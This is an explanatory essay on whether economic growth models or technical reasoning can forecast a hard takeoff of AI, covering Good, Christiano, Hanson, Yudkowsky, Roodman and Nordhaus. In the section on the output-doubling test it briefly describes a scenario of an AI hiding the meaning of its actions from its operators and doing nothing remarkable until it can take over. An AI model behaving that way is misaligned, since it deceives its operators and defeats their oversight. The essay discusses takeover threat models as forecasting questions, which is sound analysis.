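# Can economics forecast a hard takeoff of AI, or is it a technical question?

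## What hard takeoff means and what each method claims to answer

A takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff, also called a fast takeoff or "foom", would take from hours to about a year, leaving the rest of the world little time to respond. Nobody has observed one, and people who have worked on the question for decades disagree about how to estimate its likelihood. Some start from economic growth, past technologies and models of how research turns inputs into results. Others think the answer depends on how thinking machines work, which they don't think earlier trends can show. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this publicly in 2008. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took over from Hanson in arguing that takeoff would be gradual.

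### Good's argument

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), a paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good that later writers usually date to 1965. The paper defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

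An earlier version by Good (1962) includes costs. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one equal to a baby at many times the expense, and a small percentage more would buy "the level of the baby Newton and better". They could then teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. If the step from baby to Newton costs little, ability can rise sharply on a nearly flat budget.

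The argument does not establish how much each machine improves on the last, or whether a round of improvement takes a day or a decade. If the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on, the improvements never stop, but the total gain never passes about 21%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) includes gains that fizzle out among the possible results of AI improving AI. Good did predict that the first machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, in a passage quoted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vinge, a science-fiction writer, moved the date to between 2005 and 2030 and expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He reasoned by analogy that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and that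 the new minds would be to us roughly what we are to animals.

The loop can also start well before any machine is ultraintelligent. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, imagines a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of building the next AI, then successors that do 2%, 5% and 50%, until one does all of it. Takeoff happens as that feedback begins to matter, so on this picture it has no obvious starting date.

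### Speed, concentration and measure

People who ask whether takeoff will be hard are often asking several questions, one of which is how long it will take. On the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, reproduced by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Much of what people now call slow would be moderate on this scale. Alexander's history of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), gives Yudkowsky's 2008 range as a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

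Another question is whether a single project ends up in control. Alexander links this to speed, arguing that whoever has the first such AI controls a fast takeoff, while the usual contest of firms and governments decides the outcome of a slow one. The link is plausible because a laboratory six months ahead of its nearest rival would complete a three-month takeoff before the rival begins, whereas the same lead would matter little in a twenty-year takeoff. But the link can fail. A fast takeoff may be shared if a rival steals the leading system in its first week, and a slow one may still end with one winner if one state owns most of the world's advanced chips.

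People disagree most sharply about what to measure, because the usual definition of a slow takeoff uses economic output.

### The output-doubling test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it begins a doubling within one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling to finish before a two-year doubling begins. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of nearly 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. In the fast takeoff Christiano had in mind as the alternative, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

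An advantage of the test is that it can also be applied to the past, with longer intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, found one near miss. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. However, it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then declined, so the case does not technically qualify.

In the written exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the picture of growth behind the test, saying that his scenario contains no year of 3,000% growth. He expects output to grow at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. If someone counts an AI consuming the solar system in a few days as the first one-year doubling, he is willing to argue that no four-year doubling comes before it. The test would then classify the takeoff as fast, but everyone would already be dead, and the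 growth figures would have given no warning.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why economic output would change so little while AI improved so much. The first is that law and habit limit growth more than a lack of invention does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is bureaucracy. An AI that could build houses would face the same rules that now stop people from building them. The second reason is that an AI able to hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has a motive to do nothing remarkable until it can hide all of it. Its dangerous abilities therefore might not show up in sales or production.

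Christiano still expected large visible signs, such as a company like Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and sharply rising prices for chip factories' supplies. Yudkowsky conceded that spending on that scale could add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output. That would still be less than one per cent of the total, far short of a doubling.

### One curve, two verdicts

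Some of this disagreement would remain even if both men agreed on every fact about AI ability. Alexander gives the example of an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the rate of improvement is the same.

The table below works through such a case with invented numbers. AI's ability score triples every year, and a score of 50 means that AI can produce 50 units of output. The rest of the economy starts at 100 units and grows by 3% a year. In one version, the economy uses every gain immediately. In the other, nobody can use the AI until its score passes 200, perhaps because regulators forbid it or because an almost reliable system is useless.

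| Year | Ability score | World output if every gain counts at once | World output if AI is unusable below 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 101 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 105 | 103 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 111 | 106 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 123 | 109 |
| 4 | 40.5 | 153 | 113 |
| 5 | 121.5 | 237 | 116 |
| 6 | 364.5 | 484 | 484 |

When every gain in ability raises output immediately, output more than doubles between years 1 and 5 and then doubles again in a single year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. With the threshold, output rises by 13% over the same four years and then quadruples, so the takeoff is fast. The ability column is the same in both cases and contains no discontinuity, meaning a jump above the earlier trend. Researchers measure a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old rate it equals.

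The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that even without a threshold, AI progress can be gradual as technology and abrupt in GDP, because AI starts as a tiny share of the economy. According to a comment under the post, if AI output adds to human output and grows faster than roughly threefold a year, total output doubles in one year without first doubling over four. If AI output grows tenfold a year, it is still only about an eighth of human output when the first one-year doubling begins. Progress can also be abrupt as technology and gradual in GDP. For example, a system might surpass human ability within a week, but permits might then delay its use for twenty years.

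Measuring ability directly is also difficult because ability has no natural unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. When Christiano proposed to measure the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that computation, so it doubles when the task needs half as much. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be a "cool thing to measure" but doubted that it was relevant to anything important.

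### Three kinds of economic method

Economic forecasts of takeoff come in three kinds, which need different evidence and can go wrong separately.

The simplest method extrapolates from past growth. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100 and 40. The doubling time had fallen to 15 years by 1975, then rose to 20 and more. Forecasters who focus on the long-run trend expect another acceleration, while those who give more weight to the last half-century don't. The series alone can't show who is right, because it doesn't show what caused growth to speed up or slow down.

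An argument from investment incentives needs no data series. Christiano argued that if it is profitable to spend some sum on an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly profitable for someone to spend half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world, and to collect the profits in between. The conclusion gives the order of events but no date. It depends on investors seeing the opportunity and, more doubtfully, on half the money buying something comparably useful.

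The remaining kind treats research as production, with researchers, computers and existing knowledge as inputs and new knowledge as the output. Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which in Ord's notation reads:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is their individual productivity. The exponents are elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If λ is 0.5, then 1% more researchers make progress about 0.5% faster, and twice as many make it only 41% faster, because people duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.5, doubling A still speeds up further progress by 41%, but if β is 2, doubling A halves the speed.

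In this equation, AI supplies part of L. The forecast then depends on the elasticities, which economists estimate from past research by humans. The equation cannot determine whether those estimates also apply to research by machines.

### Exponential, faster than exponential, and infinite

Models like this produce curves of different shapes, and people often confuse them. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. For example, a quantity that grows 10% every month roughly triples every year.

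In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises. For example, if a quantity grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it is about 310 times its starting size after a year. Although its growth rate keeps rising, the quantity is still finite at every future date.

Some curves reach infinity at a definite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they are improving. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, then a quarter. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit within that time.

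Economists often write the speed of growth as a constant times A^r, where A is the quantity that is growing. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, A reaches infinity in finite time. For r = 2, with a constant of 1 and a starting value of 1, A reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and at time 1 it has no finite value. This formula cannot produce a curve like the one with rising monthly rates. Ord thinks that omission matters because a real improvement takes some time to help produce the next one, an interval he calls the generation time. If that interval never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds of improvement can happen before any given date, so A stays finite however large each gain is.

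Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A model with a singularity, a date at which some quantity becomes infinite, must fail before that date. The shape of a curve also does not determine whether a takeoff is hard. An ordinary exponential with a doubling time of one week would multiply a quantity by more than four thousand trillion in a year. A curve whose doublings take 1,000 years, then 500, then 250, and so on, would take 2,000 years to reach infinity.

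### What a technical method would have to show

A technical method forecasts from how a system works, what engineers can build and what would limit it. Yudkowsky's example is the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A reaction with a factor of 0.999 dies away, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. These two reactions can come from almost identical designs, and someone who knew how earlier designs had performed but lacked the theory could not tell which design would produce which.

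Forecasting a hard takeoff in this way would require the corresponding facts about AI: how much each improvement in a system adds to its power to make the next one, how long each round takes, and how far the process can run before something stops it. Ord's survey suggests that these facts vary widely. Rewriting the software scaffold around a model can take seconds, improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips could take decades. Limits might come from hardware, algorithms or a lack of training data. A technical case against hard takeoff would have to show that one of these slow steps is unavoidable or that one of these limits is low.

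Neither man had such a theory in 2021. Yudkowsky argued that evolution produced the human brain with fairly few changes from an ape's, and that engineers with a working artificial brain could make it 100 times larger by buying 100 times as many chips. When Christiano pressed him for predictions, he said he was more confident about what happens after the turbulent early stage, which leaves outsiders little to check before then. Yudkowsky complained in turn that Christiano never described a concrete AI that could double the world economy in four years but could not, in that time, lead to something that ends it.

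### Outside and inside views

Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from a class of similar past cases, and the inside view when they predict from the causes at work in the case at hand. The outside view does not correspond closely to economics, nor the inside view to engineering. A production model of research is a claim about causes, even if its elasticities come from past cases. Yudkowsky's appeal to apes and humans is an argument from a past case.

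The outside view needs a reference class, and the choice of class can decide the answer. Alexander describes the resulting game of "reference class tennis". One side can argue that AI will be slow because it is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and the other that it will be fast because it is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzee to human. AI can also be compared to the computer, which took decades to become useful, or to the atomic bomb, which went from impossible to city-destroying in a day. He extends the game to absurd comparisons, in which AI is slow like a turtle because it has a metal case, or fast like a tiger because it is dangerous. The inside view avoids this problem, but only if the forecaster has the causes right.

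## Forecasting takeoff from the history of economic growth

Hanson's reference class is the occasions when the world economy moved to a much faster rate of growth. The economic record contains two: the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. In the working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson estimated how much growth sped up each time and worked out what another change of the same size would look like.

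### Hanson's growth modes

Nobody measured output for most of human history, so Hanson used estimates reconstructed by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long had taken existing estimates of world population and assumed that people produced more per head in periods when their numbers grew faster. Hanson used this series from 10,000 BC onwards and added two other population estimates for earlier times, about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

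He then described the series as a succession of growth modes. A mode is a way of running an economy, such as hunting, that grows exponentially. A faster mode starts out tiny, and total growth hardly changes until it rivals the old mode in size. Simply adding the modes together gave a good fit, but it took four of them, and Hanson had trouble saying what the third, with a doubling time of 58 years, stood for. It seemed to be there only because the change to industry had been slow. He therefore combined an old mode x and a new mode y with a formula that allows for slow changes:

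total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the outputs of the two modes are simply added. If a is very large, total output equals that of the larger mode, so the growth rate jumps as soon as the new mode overtakes the old one. If a is close to 0, the growth rate rises gradually over a long period. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farming.

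Three economic modes were enough with this formula. The table also includes the growth of animal brains, which Hanson used as a fourth point of comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
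| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson included brain growth because a human economy could not begin until brains reached human size, though he conceded that brain growth is not obviously growth in output. His estimated doubling time for the industrial economy was 6.3 years, while world output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. His fit accounts for the difference by placing the world in the middle of a long transition, in which industry would not outweigh the older economy until 2020.

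### The next doubling time

For his forecast, Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as one of the earlier modes had. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 2,300 days. Dividing that by the earlier speedups of 144, 152 and 246 gives doubling times of 16, 15 and 9 days. He called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

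The date of the next mode is much less precise. If modes last for similar numbers of doublings of output, the next one should already have arrived, in 1976 or 1996, because industry has produced more doublings than hunting or farming did. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date becomes 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson repeated the exercise with rounder doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years, which imply speed-ups of roughly 250 and 60 times. He concluded that the economy would soon double every week to a month, but these numbers give a doubling time of three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). His range is closer to what the older figure of 6.3 years would give.

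The choice of formula matters much more than this slip. The plain sum of four modes fits the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. But under that formula, industry doubles every 15 years and the speed-ups range from about 4 to 270 times, so the next doubling time could be anything from 20 days to four years.

Hanson also tried both formulas on data that stopped in 1900. The plain sum forecast that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred formula forecast only 22-fold growth, because it put the changeover to industry in 2060 instead of 2020, although its industrial doubling time barely changed. The plain sum therefore did better on this test, though its forecast is the vaguer of the two.

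### Fast growth without a single winner

These numbers are surprising given Hanson's reputation as an opponent of hard takeoff. If the old economy doubles every 15 years, the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, and the change is as gradual as the change to industry, his formula gives growth of 4.9%, 5.6%, 8.5% and 22% in the four years before output first doubles within a single year. Output rises by only 47% over those four years, so Hanson's forecast would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's output-doubling test.

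Hanson argues that this growth would not require any machine to be smarter than a person. If machines could do most mental work as well as people do, firms could produce workers much faster than parents and schools can. The cost of those workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing, which has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. This would affect much of the economy because wages make up about two-thirds of income. He argues that a breakthrough in farming, mining, energy or transport could not produce the same growth, because each is only a small part of a rich economy. More people would also use and develop computers, so computers would improve faster still. Hanson thought the most likely route was to scan human brains and simulate them. On this account, the economy could double every few weeks without a takeoff in ability, since no machine would ever need to surpass the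 human mind.

Hanson doubts that a single machine could make one breakthrough after another by itself, unnoticed, and take over the world. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he called such scenarios interesting but unlikely to happen soon. A tractor or a building depends on thousands of parts, so even a large improvement in one part usually adds little to the whole. Most small improvements come from builders and users rather than research laboratories. A large system therefore tends to improve smoothly, and the world economy, the largest system, should improve most smoothly.

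The growth series cannot support this part of his argument, because it adds up everyone's output without showing who produced it. In Hanson's own account, farming began when a few of the world's 4 million people settled down, and their communities soon made up most of the population. Very fast growth also makes a head start more valuable. If two otherwise equal firms double in size every 15 years and one is two months ahead, the leader is less than 1% larger. If they double every 16 days, the leader is about 14 times larger. Trade and copying would have to spread the gains within weeks to keep one project from dominating. Whether they would depends on how innovations spread, which past growth rates don't measure.

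### Growth that feeds on itself

Hanson's modes show how much growth changed but not why. The economist Michael Kremer had proposed a cause in 1993, in a model that Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes and builds on. More people make more discoveries, and once somebody has made a discovery, everyone can use it. Discoveries raise output. As long as most people lived close to subsistence, extra output fed extra people, who made more discoveries. In its simplest form the model is:

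growth rate of population = s · (population)^B

Here s is a constant, and B is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to population. If B is above 0, population reaches infinity at a definite date. Kremer compared the growth of world population between successive dates with its size at the start of each interval, using estimates that go back a million years. With data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, which means that doubling the population multiplies its growth rate by 2.3.

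This stopped working soon after 1960. That year, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and, apparently joking, predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, now only weeks away. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, because people had fewer children as they grew richer.

Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the equation to world output instead of population, with data from 10,000 BC to 2019. He also added random shocks, so that a plague in one century can delay later growth. His model therefore assigns probabilities to a range of possible histories, whereas Kremer's gives a single curve.

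Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. Output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, so the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that nine, and infinitely many would occur by about 2060. Roodman's median date for infinite output is earlier, 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, mainly because his curve, fitted to 12,000 years of data, was rising faster by 2019 than the actual economy. In his model, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

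Roodman thinks the prediction of infinite output shows that the model leaves out something that would matter when growth is that fast, such as limits on natural resources. When he added resources that economic activity uses up, a simulated economy took off and then collapsed to nothing. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He names AI as the most plausible cause of a great increase in output.

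The simulated histories appear to fit the data very well, with actual output mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language account, describes a harder test that forecasts each data point only from the ones before it. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The four data points since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations. The model therefore failed to predict both the Industrial Revolution and the slower growth of recent decades, which is a serious weakness in a method for forecasting the next acceleration.

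The model does even worse with output per person. Fitted to that series, its median simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BC.

### How much two transitions can show

Hanson's forecast of the next speed-up rests on only two economic cases, farming (a 246-fold speed-up) and industry (144-fold). If speed-ups follow a lognormal distribution, as many growth rates do, these two cases give a 90% prediction interval of roughly 10-fold to 3,500-fold. The next doubling time could then be anything from 16 hours to seven months. Adding an earlier speed-up, from the growth of animal brains to hunting, narrows that range to between five days and five weeks, so much of the forecast's apparent precision comes from data that isn't economic.

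The older data are also partly guesses. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for a book on the long-term future, describes the approach behind all six population datasets it compares as "educated guess-work". Roodman quotes one widely used dataset's assurance to readers that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

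Roodman found specific faults in the numbers that Hanson used:

- Hanson's estimate for 2 million BC comes from genetic evidence. It covers only the breeding population from which people today descend, and the total population may have been larger.
- The half million for 750,000 BC appears to contain an arithmetical error. The inhabited area and population density in the original source multiply to 9.65 million.
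- De Long estimated ancient incomes from a relation between income and population growth that held from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War. His method has income per head rising between AD 1 and AD 1000, but estimates that the economic historian Angus Maddison published later show a slight fall.
- De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for new kinds of goods, but made no such allowance for earlier centuries.

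Errors like these have a modest effect on the forecast. If the population in 2 million BC was ten times larger than Hanson assumed, the hunting economy doubled about every 374,000 years, and the shortest estimate of the next doubling time falls from nine days to about six. Such errors do more to weaken the claim that hunting was a growth mode at all, because only two data points describe the time before 10,000 BC. If the later one should be 9.65 million, the population shrank before farming began.

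A more basic problem is that different curves can fit the same past but imply different futures. Hanson also fitted a hyperbola, and the best one reached infinity in 2004. Its average error was 10%, much worse than that of his modes. Roodman's more careful version fits far better, but the date it gives for the explosion moves as new data come in. With data up to 2000, the median date is 2031 using his own figures, or 2022 using De Long's. Adding the next 19 years of his data moves the median to 2047, so the explosion was only three years closer in 2019 than it had been in 2000.

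Output has also grown more slowly than Hanson's preferred fit implies. The fit implies about 2.7-fold growth between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled in Roodman's series, or grew about 2.3-fold with an allowance for new goods at De Long's rate.

Some economists doubt that productivity growth is even exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) argues that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, grows by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. If productivity rises from 100 to 102 this year, it would still rise by only 2 a year when it reached 200, so its growth rate would fall from 2% to 1%. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) report strong evidence for this across countries and periods. To fit the distant past, however, Philippon needs the yearly amount to increase around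 1650, 1830 and 1930. His model therefore describes a growth rate that falls between rare jumps, and it does not predict when the next jump will happen.

To answer the complaint about ancient data, Roodman raised and then lowered every figure in proportion to its uncertainty, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. In standard models, if output feeds back into every input, including technology and population, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate. Economists get steady growth by assuming that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model. In the United States, income per head has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820 even though population growth has fallen to a quarter of its earlier rate, and no equally simple theory explains why.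 The steady growth of the last two centuries might therefore be temporary.

Hanson's defence is more modest. He thinks it would be foolish either to expect every past pattern to continue or to ignore the patterns, and he points out that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic. In a later version of his paper, from December 2000, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

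These replies give good reasons not to assume that growth must stay at 3%, but they don't support the predicted dates or doubling times. The best case for another acceleration rests on Kremer's mechanism rather than on a curve fitted to past growth. The feedback weakened when extra output stopped leading to extra people. If machines could do the work of people, including research, extra output could again add workers, because factories could build them. Growth models with AI as a research input start from this step. Past growth can't show whether machines will be able to do that work, or whether old trends will still hold once the innovators have changed.

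### Looking for early signs

Even if the long record cannot date an acceleration, recent data might show one starting. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he first circulated in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021. He starts from the fact that the cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014 without any comparable effect on the economy. He explains that production also needs labour, energy and materials, and that consumers need goods such as food, which electronics can't replace.

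The outcome then depends on how easily computing can replace these other inputs. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use 2.4 times as much computing per worker and spend 19% more on it relative to wages. If the price keeps falling, computing comes to dominate production and growth keeps rising. With an elasticity of 0.8, firms use only 1.7 times as much computing per worker and spend 13% less on it relative to wages, so further improvements in computing matter less and less.

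Nordhaus first tested substitution by consumers. He checked whether American households from 1929 to 2012 spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, using 89 categories of spending. On the whole, they spent a shrinking share on those goods, which implies an elasticity of substitution below 1. The result is not decisive, because unlimited growth in his model requires easy substitution in production, not in consumption.

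For the economy as a whole Nordhaus proposed six signs:

- capital replaces labour easily (an elasticity above 1);
- productivity growth rises;
- capital's share of income rises;
- capital grows relative to output;
- information technology makes up a growing share of capital;
- more productivity growth escapes the official statistics.

He concluded that the singularity was not near. According to Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, four of the six signs point in the wrong direction.

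These tests assume that the ease of substitution changes slowly enough for past data to be a guide. Hanson's 2008 article gives a reason to doubt this, comparing human tasks to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. If many tasks lie on a broad plateau, the sea can rise for decades without covering much land, and then a small rise floods nearly all of it. Measured substitution would look weak until shortly before machines could replace most workers.

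Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) turns Nordhaus's approach into a regular monitor. It keeps three of his six signs. It drops two because they are hard to measure, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because a takeoff might eventually lower it instead of raising it. It adds measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. For each measure, the lab simulates how it would probably have moved after 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence.

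On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence of transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The strong evidence came from capital's share of income and from the share of business assets made up of software and research. Output growth and both measures of productivity growth were neutral, and the researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, we would expect about 0.6 strong results and 1.8 mild ones by chance, so the actual count is somewhat high. But both strong indicators had been rising for years before recent AI systems appeared, and the researchers hold the baseline at its 2010 level, so the continuation of an old trend counts as evidence. Real interest rates moved from neutral in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's earlier edition to mild in July, a change too small to mean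 much.

Productivity figures can also mislead in the other direction. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. Over the same period, total factor productivity grew by only 0.07%, as adjusted by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment.

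Even a reliable signal might come late. In the version of Hanson's transition worked out above, growth is only 5.6% three years before output doubles within a single year, and 8.5% two years before. The Stanford tracker averages each indicator over a year, which would shorten that warning.

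## The objection that past trends fail when the innovators themselves change

Hanson and Roodman both extrapolate from past growth, which human minds produced. Yudkowsky objects that this growth stops being a guide once something other than a human mind does the inventing. He and Hanson argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, which appear with both men's comments in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

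Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that long-run trends were suggestive but weak evidence. They differed most over the chance that a single hand-written AI would go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning. Hanson put this chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### Tested concepts and new ones

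Hanson saw the dispute as a choice between abstractions, which are concepts that ignore some details of a thing to bring out others. His example in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* is a hammer. We need its length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall, and neither description is deeper than the other. For the creation of machine minds, Hanson preferred concepts from the study of innovation and economic growth, because thousands of researchers had tried them on many kinds of cases over decades. Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had mostly worked out himself, and Hanson thought Yudkowsky had to show that they were useful.

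Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that we should ask why anyone groups things together. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people who drank it. We can also predict this from what the poison does to the junction between nerves and muscles, even if we have never seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky thought that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one class nearly assumed Hanson's conclusion, since all they obviously shared was a sudden increase in growth. Hanson answered that a sudden increase in growth, caused by stronger feedback, was also the distinctive feature of Yudkowsky's scenario.

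In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky explains when he would trust each way of forecasting. If we can predict every part of a system precisely, as with a moon rocket, we can calculate an unprecedented result. If a project resembles many earlier ones and planners tend to be too optimistic, we should take the outside view and expect the usual result. But if the underlying causes have changed, he thinks the best we can do is picture the new causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. With this "weak inside view", he could say that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve. He admitted that until Hanson raised the matter, it had never occurred to him that he should be able to get numbers from his view.

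He imagines a world in which engineers think a million times faster than people do, and says he would be "downright indignant" if technology then advanced more slowly than before. It is hard to disagree, but the example doesn't show much about how large the speedup would be. If engineers spend 1% of their time waiting for experiments or factories, and faster thinking can't shorten the wait, then even infinitely fast thinking makes the work only 100 times faster. If they spend 10% of their time waiting, the limit is 10 times.

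The direction of the change also can't settle the argument with Hanson, because he himself expected the economy's doubling time to fall from years to weeks. The dispute was over whether one machine would account for the acceleration, and answering that requires premises beyond the weak inside view. Hanson also gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his own series would not continue roughly as before.

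### The Lucas critique

Economists have a well-known version of Yudkowsky's objection. Suppose that for many years a country had 6% unemployment when prices rose by 2% a year, and 4% when they rose by 5%. The government decides to hold inflation at 5% to keep unemployment low. At first this works, because workers agreed their wages when they expected 2% inflation, so firms' prices rise faster than wages and extra hiring is profitable. Then workers come to expect 5% inflation and ask for matching raises. The extra hiring is no longer profitable, and unemployment goes back to 6% with inflation still at 5%. The old figures were accurate, but they came from a period when people expected low inflation.

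Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the Phillips curve, the observed relation between inflation and unemployment. He concluded that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model what the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) applies the argument to AI. Its main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which people often extend to computing power. In 2001 Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart on which a $1,000 computer first equals one human brain and later a billion, all on the same trend. He asked why minds with a billion times as much computing power would improve chips at the same pace as human engineers. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of machine superintelligence.

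Yudkowsky's own simple calculation points to the opposite conclusion. As in Solomonoff's example, the researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 18 months, infinitely many take 36 months. Yudkowsky does not believe this as a quantitative estimate. The calculation assumes that every doubling is equally difficult, but he notes in his paper that Intel has spent exponentially more on research to keep chips improving.

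If the first doubling of computing power takes 18 months, and each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, the pace of later doublings depends on how much more research each one needs. If each needs 1.5 times as much as the last, it takes 75% as long, and infinitely many doublings fit into six years. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes 18 months, as in ordinary Moore's law. If each needs three times as much, progress slows. Yudkowsky observes that computing power has doubled faster than Intel's costs, which favours acceleration, but the calculation also assumes that faster thinking speeds up everything else needed to make a chip.

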